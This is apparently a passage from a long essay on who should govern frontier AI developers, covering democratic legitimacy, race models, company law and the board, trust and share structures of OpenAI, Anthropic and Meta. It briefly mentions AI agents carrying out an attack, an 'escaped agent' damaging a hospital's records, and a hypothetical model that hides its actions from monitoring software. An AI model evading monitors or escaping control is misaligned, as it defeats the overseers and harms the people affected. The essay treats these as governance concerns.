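Wielinga and Buijsman answer several of these points. Himmelreich accepts that something with a pervasive impact on people's lives needs democratic legitimation, but holds that AI never has such an impact by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant powers. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social media networks and search engines have this impact only because of their algorithms, and that civil servants often introduce fraud-detection systems without any policy choice by elected politicians. They concede more on resources, proposing to pay participants and agreeing that it is unfair to ask people to take part where they cannot do so effectively. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight common sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, though they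 accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

Himmelreich's account fits frontier developers badly, because the institution with the impact is the company itself, and no electorate gave it its powers. But his positive proposal, to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, is compatible with the numbered argument. That argument requires authorisation but leaves open how much of it should come from citizens taking part directly. A regulator that answered to elected politicians and could refuse a training run might provide enough authorisation.

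### Whether knowledge gives a right to rule

Another defence is that developers understand AI better than anyone who might overrule them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund answers such claims to power with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A passenger who navigates better than the captain does not gain command of the ship. Estlund thinks authority must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. Lazar also denies that competence alone gives anyone a right to power.

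Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) defends *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, on the grounds that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others, not that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. A defendant has a right not to be convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence, and in Brennan's view citizens have a similar right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions that an electorate makes ignorantly or in bad faith. One of his remedies is to give extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge. His argument is uncomfortable for anyone who wants the public to set limits on AI, since few voters could explain how to monitor a model's reasoning.

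Brennan's argument helps developers less than it seems to, because executives have to meet the same standard as voters. OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' July attack, and good faith is hard to establish when the people deciding stand to gain billions. Technical expertise also "is not the only expertise needed" for good collective decisions about AI, as an essay from Publix argues. A researcher may be the best judge of how likely a safeguard is to fail, but the researcher and a patient could disagree about whether to take that chance for an earlier cancer drug without either making a technical mistake. Brennan's argument better supports putting experts inside public bodies than leaving decisions with companies.

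### A developer that is never wrong

Imagine a developer that everyone knows will always make the best available choice about what to train, when to release it and how to share the gains. The developer explains itself to nobody, and no court, government or shareholder can overrule it.

This developer poses no risk of wrongful interference to anyone, so the objection from liberty does not apply. Lazar's other two objections remain, because people live under an arrangement they did not make and cannot change. Suppose they ask for a switch that would end the developer's power. If they would never use it by mistake, the switch would have no downside, and the developer would have no good reason to refuse it. If there were a small chance that they would use it by mistake and cause a disaster, many people would give it up. Lazar accepts that a good enough end can override the objections, as long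 as there is no less objectionable way to achieve it about as well, but he thinks something would still be wrong with the arrangement. A philosopher who judges institutions purely by their results would see nothing wrong with it.

That disagreement matters less for real companies, which are never certain to choose well. A developer that was right 95 percent of the time would get ten independent decisions all right only about 60 percent of the time. Outsiders could learn its success rate only by examining its decisions, which is part of holding it to account. People also disagree about what "best" means. Those who care only about results and those who care about equal standing therefore both have good reason to want real developers to answer to somebody.

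### Altman's bargain

In an interview with Politico published on 4 October 2026, Altman said, while explaining how OpenAI differs from Anthropic, that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and "people having the agency". He would not give these up even for a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm, according to The Business Times' *‘Should accept some bad things happening’*. But he refuses to accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* reports that he also supports tougher regulation in some areas.

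Senator Sanders asked which bad things Altman meant, and listed mass unemployment, surveillance and extinction. Altman had ruled out extinction. Cybernews' *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash* reports that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois objected to Altman deciding for humanity at all. Austin also wrote that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice.

The remark is ordinary as an opinion about policy. Every country that allows cars accepts some road deaths, and Altman is as free as anyone else to argue for a similar trade-off with AI. But he also runs a company that decides when to release its models, so he can act on that trade-off before anyone has agreed to it. Even if his forecast of the total good and harm is correct, the benefits to other people don't compensate a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack.

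Altman's appeal to agency conflates access to AI with a say in how it is governed. In the same interview he said that AI must be "democratized and put into people's hands", according to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026). Someone with a ChatGPT account can do more than before, but has no more say over the risks that OpenAI takes. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes democratising the use of AI from democratising its development, profits and governance, and points out that these can conflict. For example, democratic governance may require restricting access to some systems if the public wants that. An essay from New Global Politics similarly argues that democracy is much more than access, and that it centres on a fair and equal procedure for making collective decisions.

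Altman also rejected the idea that "a single lab in San Francisco" should hold the technology, prevent harm and hand out the benefits. The argument from legitimacy supports him, since a cautious company has no more right to rule than a bold one. But that idea is a poor description of Anthropic's policy, because Amodei has proposed outside tests with legal authority to block a release. Still, in promising not to bend to political pressure, Amodei assumes a right to decide, just as Altman does in his bargain.

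In polls cited by Austin, 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In another poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. These results make it hard to maintain that the public has tacitly accepted Altman's terms, though polls do not determine who has the right to decide. Elected officials have been closer to Altman's side, since President Trump has largely dismissed calls for new restrictions.

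A legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, could make the bargain legitimate by deciding which harms developers may risk, who compensates the victims, and how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic. OpenAI has so far set the threshold for catastrophe itself, as it did with Astra in August.

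## Why private control and public consequences come apart

A developer that sets its own threshold for catastrophic risk may choose a different one than the public would, because a rival may release first if it waits and because other people will suffer most of the harm if it releases too early. People often call both problems competitive pressure, but solving one can leave the other unsolved. The examples below use illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

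### The race

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model, and each must either release it now or test it longer. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 8, 8 | 3, 12 |
| **A releases early** | 12, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B waits, A gets 12 by releasing early and 8 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 5 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. Releasing early is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So even if neither is reckless or greedy, both release early and get 5 each, when they could have had 8 each if both had waited.

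A binding agreement to wait would help both developers, but a mere promise would not, because a developer that trusted its rival to wait would gain 4 by releasing early. If someone could fine an early releaser more than 4, waiting would become the best choice whatever the rival did, and each developer would be 3 better off. If only half of all breaches were detected, the fine would have to be more than 8. Amodei's September appeal for a slowdown included no such penalty.

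### Harm to outsiders

Now suppose a developer has no rival. Releasing early gains it 4 but causes an expected harm of 10, of which the developer bears 2 through repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. It releases early because its net gain is 2, although society as a whole loses 6. Economists call the other 8 of harm an *externality* because it falls on people other than the one who caused it.

An agreement among firms would not solve this problem, because two developers in this position would each gain 2 from early release and would therefore agree to release. Merging them would not solve it either. The developer would decide against early release if it had to bear more than 40 percent of the harm or pay a tax of more than 2 on early release. Otherwise, someone with authority over it would have to forbid the release.

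### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

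In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the two effects balance, so se/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero. A higher μ, meaning skill matters more relative to cutting corners, also reduces the risk.

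Information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, and it is the same if every team also knows the others'. Teams that know they are weak cut corners to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. On this model, publishing capability scores, as OpenAI did with its perplexity scores, could add to the danger. But Armstrong and his co-authors point out that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to reach any agreement.

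More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, which include a single winner and equal enmity among all the teams, so they are not forecasts. The model also leaves out bystanders. In the model, a team with no rival would choose complete safety because it gains nothing from a disaster, whereas the lone developer in the earlier example released early because most of the harm fell on other people.

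### What company law requires of directors

Directors who approved that release would be following *shareholder primacy*, the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit. In the best-known defence of this view, published in 1970, Milton Friedman argued that executives who spend shareholders' money on social causes are in effect taxing those shareholders without having been elected, and that companies should pursue profit within the law. Critics of AI developers make a similar complaint about unelected power, but Friedman concluded that harm to outsiders is the government's responsibility.

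*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a 2017 argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that directors should serve *shareholder welfare*, which includes whatever shareholders care about besides money. They reason that governments cannot regulate every harm perfectly, and that some harms cost less to avoid than to repair. Not burning coal, for example, is cheaper than removing the pollution from the air afterwards. Their approach would help if Anthropic's shareholders were worried about a dangerous release, since they could not undo it later by giving away their dividends. But directors would still consider people who own no shares only as far as shareholders cared about them.

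A Meta shareholder sued in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, arguing that directors should not pursue profits that damage the wider economy because most investors own shares across it. Laster (2024), the judge in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. He called externalities a serious concern but thought regulation could address them better than company law. He also cited a warning that investors who own competing firms may gain if those firms produce less and charge more. An investor who owned both A and B would want them to stop racing, since 8 + 8 is the highest total in the table, but might also want them to overcharge their customers.

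A board may still choose to be careful. Laster accepts that directors can consider society's interests when this serves the company's long-term value. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) likewise distinguishes between being required to reduce harm to people outside the company and being free to do so.

Relying on regulation to control harm works only if companies don't weaken it. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, long argued for strong rules outside company law. Laster notes that since retiring, Strine has shown more sympathy for people who want to change company law itself, because powerful companies can make the political process less able to protect people. Strine (2025), writing about the corporate use of AI, stresses both the importance of external regulation and the danger of letting corporations undermine it.

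### The public benefit corporation

The public benefit corporation is an attempt to change directors' duty by making them balance profit against other interests. But under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people the company affects or is meant to benefit. They satisfy their duty to shareholders if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict, so this rule can protect a director who would profit from an early release.

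Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests. Those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, a price at which $2 million buys about 18,000 shares, so a small investment fund could bring a case. A hospital that lost its records to an escaped agent could not sue under this duty, however little weight the directors had given its interests, and would have to rely on other law, such as negligence. The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it does not have to publish the report unless its own rules require it.

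Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but no court ruled on its directors' duties until July 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). MPower Financing was short of cash and agreed to a deal that let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued the directors who approved it. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for its shareholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

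The court dismissed the claims partly because the shareholders had complained only about how the directors looked after the shareholders' money. The ruling helps directors who want to reject a higher bid to protect the company's purpose. It doesn't settle what would happen to directors who neglected that purpose, because nobody accused these directors of doing so. The corporate form may add little to the freedom directors already had. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that even in ordinary companies, courts rarely second-guess careful decisions by directors who have no conflicts of interest.

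### Whether directors protect other people

In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, pledged to serve all *stakeholders*, meaning employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School tested the pledge in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) by examining bylaws, governance guidelines and other company documents from the two years after the pledge. The documents were more consistent with the pledge being public relations than with it being a real commitment.

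*‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2020) had already concluded that corporate leaders can be expected to protect other people only when this doesn't hurt the share price. Company documents are indirect evidence of behaviour, and unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, few of these companies were founded for a mission. Still, the finding counts against assuming that directors will give up profit just because the law allows it. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, by the same two scholars, warns that this assumption distracts people from the legislation that would protect them.

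### Amoral drift

Even directors who want to protect outsiders may face pressure to stop. Hart and Zingales call this *amoral drift*. For example, a bidder might offer shareholders a high price for a company, planning to make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan, but one holding hardly affects the result, so each feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who foresee such a bid can keep control by adopting the polluting plan themselves.

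A hostile bidder could not buy control of Anthropic while its founders hold most of the votes. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people, and that the danger comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company cannot do without. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it had no shareholders to answer to. But the staff threatened to leave, and the threat was credible because Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had invested billions in it, offered all of them jobs. The staff also had money at stake. During the crisis some investors considered marking their investments down to zero, and a few months later a share sale valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

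The chapter describes its account of the staff's motives as speculation. The staff may have supported Altman out of loyalty, or because they did not think the board had justified its decision. Whatever their reasons, the board had the formal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last.

One remedy would be to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that has itself drifted from the company's mission might choose an easy test. Such awards usually run for three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. A company could instead borrow from investors who share its mission, on terms that turn the debt into shares if it abandons that mission, and use the money to pay its staff in cash. Few investors would lend on those terms. The chapter concludes that people who believe AI seriously threatens society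 should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

A board protected from investors can still serve the public badly. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter point out that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up for the mission. The only earlier case they find is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, and they argue that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one company.

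### The defence of private control

Even if directors' duties are weak, defenders of private control can argue that competition, expertise, reputation and the courts restrain developers. Competition stops any one developer from dictating terms to everyone, and customers who dislike one company's model can use another's. But it also pushes developers to race, and in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams increases the danger.

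Competition among a few companies doesn't spread power very widely either. Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* describes how shares with extra votes let founders keep control with a minority of the equity, while American states compete for companies by giving directors more legal protection. Under a new Nasdaq rule, a very large company can join a leading index after 15 trading days, and index funds then have to buy its shares regardless of how it is run.

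Developers also know more about their own models than anyone else, but this knowledge doesn't remove the incentive to cause harm. The lone developer in the example knows the expected harm exactly and releases anyway. According to the complaint in the Meta case, Meta's internal research linked Instagram use to worse body image in one in three teenage girls, and the company took no action because young users were vital to its revenue. The court assumed these allegations were true only to decide whether the case could proceed. The research reached the public through a whistleblower.

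Reputation gives companies a reason to care about such findings. Laster writes that directors who turn their company into a "pariah" cannot create durable value for its shareholders. Reputational pressure works best when people can see the harm, trace it to the company and take their business elsewhere. Anthropic's record share sale came only a month after it disclosed the false murder tip, but that harm was small, so a severe reaction would have been surprising. A much larger harm might ruin a developer's reputation, but only after the harm had occurred.

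Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, addresses this incentive. If courts made the lone developer pay for all 10 units of expected harm, it would lose 6 by releasing early, so it would wait. This could work well for harms that victims can prove and trace, such as the cost of restoring a hospital's records. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the expected harm of 10 comes from a 1 percent chance of 1,000 units of damage, and the company is worth 200. Even if a court awarded full damages, the victims could collect only 200, and shareholders would not have to make up the rest. The developer's expected cost would be 2, again a fifth of the expected harm, so it would release early. To make developers take account of harms larger than they could pay for, a legislature would have to act before the release, for example by requiring them to buy insurance or obtain permission.

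## Boards, trusts and founder shares: who can stop an AI company from inside

Until a legislature requires companies to get permission before releasing a model, stopping a dangerous release falls mainly to people inside the company. How much they can do depends on who can release a model, who can stop a release, who can dismiss those people, and who can change the rules that gave them their powers. The rules matter because a chief executive who can abolish a safety committee can get around its veto.

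*Control rights* are the right to decide what a company does, and *cash-flow rights* are the right to a share of its profits or value. An ordinary share carries both, so someone who buys a tenth of the shares gets a tenth of the votes and a tenth of the dividends. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have all separated the two and given control to different people, so ownership alone doesn't show who controls them.

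### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money that large models require. The non-profit's directors controlled the subsidiary, so its investors gained a claim on profits but no vote. Few corporate boards have had as much freedom as these directors, who could halt a release, dismiss the chief executive and choose new directors.

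On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, Fortune (2026) reports. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

People still disagree about why the board acted. Fortune cites reports that safety was part of the reason, but an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. OpenAI, led by a board that had taken office because of the crisis, published only a summary of that review in March 2024, so the finding deserves some caution. The two explanations may also overlap, because directors learn most of what they know about a company's models from its executives. If they stop believing the chief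 executive, they can't oversee safety properly, even when no particular model is in dispute.

### OpenAI since the restructuring

In October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and took a 26 percent economic stake. It also kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, which gives it ultimate control over who runs the business despite its minority stake.

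OpenAI recorded that power in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state and could have gone to court to oppose the restructuring. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum also explicitly authorizes the Safety and Security Committee, a group within the non-profit, to require changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This matters because the company writes those thresholds. The committee can act on a danger they don't cover without having to show that anyone broke a rule.

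Most releases would never reach that point. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

This arrangement is weak because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. If they approved a release as commercial directors, they would have to decide as Foundation directors whether to remove themselves for it. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. But she also said of directors with both roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

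OpenAI has tried to reduce this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, became a Foundation director in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. He can report what he hears there to the Foundation's board, which has the power to replace the commercial directors. However, even a Foundation director with no other role oversees a charity whose wealth depends on the company. At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion.

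Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works. Aprill points out that OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about its governance, so the committee could use its power often, or never, without the public finding out.

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued to reverse its restructuring. He also asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the non-profit arm and remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). On 18 May 2026 a jury took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, which also reports that Musk announced an appeal. An antitrust claim about how OpenAI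 and Microsoft raised money was still open at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

The verdict showed how little a donor can do to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose once the time limit for suing has passed, which leaves attorneys general as the most important outside enforcers. It didn't settle whether OpenAI had been faithful to that purpose.

Selling shares to the public would at least force OpenAI to disclose more. The company filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*) but later postponed the plan. On 4 November Brockman said the company would probably be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

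### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic made that disclosure on 26 October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its November listing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors and founders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
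| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| **F** | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| **N** | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Class F consists of a single share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide every general shareholder vote. Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. He owned only about 2 percent of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The founders also held about 1.7 billion Class A shares in total at the end of September, according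 to Financial Express, worth roughly $190 billion at the opening price of $111.50.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design, describe the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Its other members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, observes that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, just before a listing that would put the structure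 under more pressure.

Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He added that Anthropic's founders helped select the original trustees, which could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, worries instead that the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. A trustee with a distinguished career in economics may be excellent at choosing directors but unable to tell whether a safety test was any good.

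The trust's main power is over the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei but can elect directors who would. It also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about risk. Anthropic expects the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and not to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, it expects them to make sure that executives have reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can also stop company decisions, but Anthropic mentions only the power to elect and remove directors on the cover of its prospectus.

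The trust is known to have used its power only to appoint directors. In May 2025 it appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board (*Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, Advanced Television, 2025). By early October 2026 it had filled three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by loops. The other three directors included Daniela Amodei and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. The trust had the right to appoint a majority, but its directors could not outvote the other three while its fourth seat was empty.

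Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust, which was designed to be independent, can elect most of the board. Companies with this status don't need an independent nominating and governance committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had chosen both as directors.

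### Overruling the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Loops found no provision for this in the pre-listing certificate of incorporation, the document that sets out shareholders' rights. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's agreement as well as supermajorities of several share classes. From this, loops concluded that any way around the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was then private.

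Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus, along with an agreement among the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees appear to vote through Class E shares, which carry voting rights but no financial rights, and which they lose if they go to work for a competitor.

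The trustees are therefore well protected against investors, and probably against founders whose staff disagree with them, but much less so against founders whose staff support them. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had no formal power over the board, so they had to threaten to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could instead help to defeat the trust by voting.

Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share disappears, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, according to KSL. Most large American companies have abandoned this arrangement, called a staggered board, because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. It also slows a takeover, because a buyer can replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. If the trust's special share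 had also gone, a buyer who won every vote would normally need two annual elections to replace four of the seven directors. If the Class T share passed to somebody who didn't support Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but outsiders would have no legal means of enforcing that duty.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

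Founders of technology companies usually keep control more simply, through *dual-class shares*, in which one class carries more votes per share than the other. Benzinga describes the practice as common among founder-led companies. Suppose a founder owns a fraction x of the company's shares, and that the founder's shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one. The founder then has 10x / (1 + 9x) of the votes, which is more than half when x is greater than 1/11. A founder with just over 9 percent of the company can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. With 13 percent, close to Mark Zuckerberg's stake in Meta in recent years, the founder has about 60 percent of the votes.

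Zuckerberg is also Meta's chief executive, so he can replace the directors who are meant to supervise him. At Alphabet, which owns Google, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held a slim majority of the votes for years, but neither is chief executive. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, therefore answers to two people who could vote out the board that employs him. Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose 2026 listing concentrated power in his hands, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports.

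Anthropic's founders have less power than Zuckerberg in some ways. They need four people to agree, they cannot choose most of the board without overruling the trust, and their special share lasts only while enough of them remain. But they could sell all their ordinary shares and keep their 50.1 percent, whereas Zuckerberg would lose his majority if he sold most of his shares.

### A disputed release

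Suppose a new model meets all its developer's published safety thresholds. In the last week of testing, researchers find that it can sometimes hide what it is doing from the software that monitors it. They want three more months to study the problem. A rival will launch a similar model in ten days, and the chief executive wants to release on schedule.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend a delay, and Altman could reject its advice. The researchers would then need to reach Kolter's committee, which could halt the release even though the model had met the thresholds. If Altman went ahead anyway, the Foundation could replace the commercial directors with people willing to dismiss him, and the attorney general could object that OpenAI had broken the memorandum. Kolter's committee thus has clear authority to stop a release, but whether it would do so in time depends on how quickly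 its members learned of the problem and whether they trusted worried researchers over executives who said the risk was small.

It is less clear who would decide at Anthropic. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The board could still order a delay. If the trust had filled all four of its seats and all four directors backed a delay, they would win by four votes to three. But one director, whom few people outside the company have heard of, could reverse that result by siding with Amodei. The trust would then have to replace that director before the ten days ran out. The founders might then ask employees to help them overrule the trust, but organising that vote would probably take longer than the dispute.

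At Meta, Zuckerberg would decide, or would let someone else decide. The directors could vote for a delay, but they would know that he could replace them. No trust or foundation stands above him, so the researchers could only persuade him, resign, or take their concerns to a regulator or the press. One person could therefore make a mistaken release more easily at Meta than at the other companies. Whether the release could be reversed would depend on how Meta made the model available. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June because the models ran on computers it controlled. Meta has published the weights of some past models, which are the files needed to run them. If it did so again, the mistake would be permanent, because no company can recall weights once others have copied them.

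### Whether insulation from investors helps

Anthropic argues that its founders and trustees need protection from investors to pursue its mission. A careful developer sometimes has to delay or abandon a profitable product, and directors whom investors can replace may avoid doing so for fear of losing their seats. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its decisions might conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times reports. It also said the structure could make an unwanted merger, a takeover bid or the removal of directors more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

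So many investors bought shares that it may be a sign they don't expect the mission to cost them much. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators but won't otherwise slow down on its own, because it wants other developers to slow down as well. If he is right, its founders would be free to ignore investors but would still have to keep up with competitors. Protection from investors helps a developer in that position only if it is willing to fall behind.

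The objection to insulation is that it protects whoever is in charge, whether or not they serve the mission. For years, Meta resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, according to The Straits Times. The activists could not outvote Zuckerberg, and Meta paid only after the alleged harm had occurred. The case shows that investors sometimes press a company to be more careful. It doesn't prove that dual-class shares caused the harm, because other investors might not have supported the activists even if all shares had carried equal votes.

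Fried makes a similar complaint about the guardians of Ben & Jerry's, who he told Fortune "could do whatever they wanted". Several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from its owner, Unilever. An ice-cream company's guardians can do only limited damage to outsiders, but an AI developer's could also fail by being too permissive, and investors would then have little reason to complain.

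Protecting a company's leaders from investors is therefore most defensible when they still answer to somebody else. Anthropic's founders answer partly to the trust, and OpenAI's executives to the Foundation, while Zuckerberg answers to nobody inside Meta. But Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the people Anthropic might harm have no vote in the choice. Voters have more direct control over the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are elected and who both reviewed OpenAI's restructuring.

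### When staff and suppliers can leave

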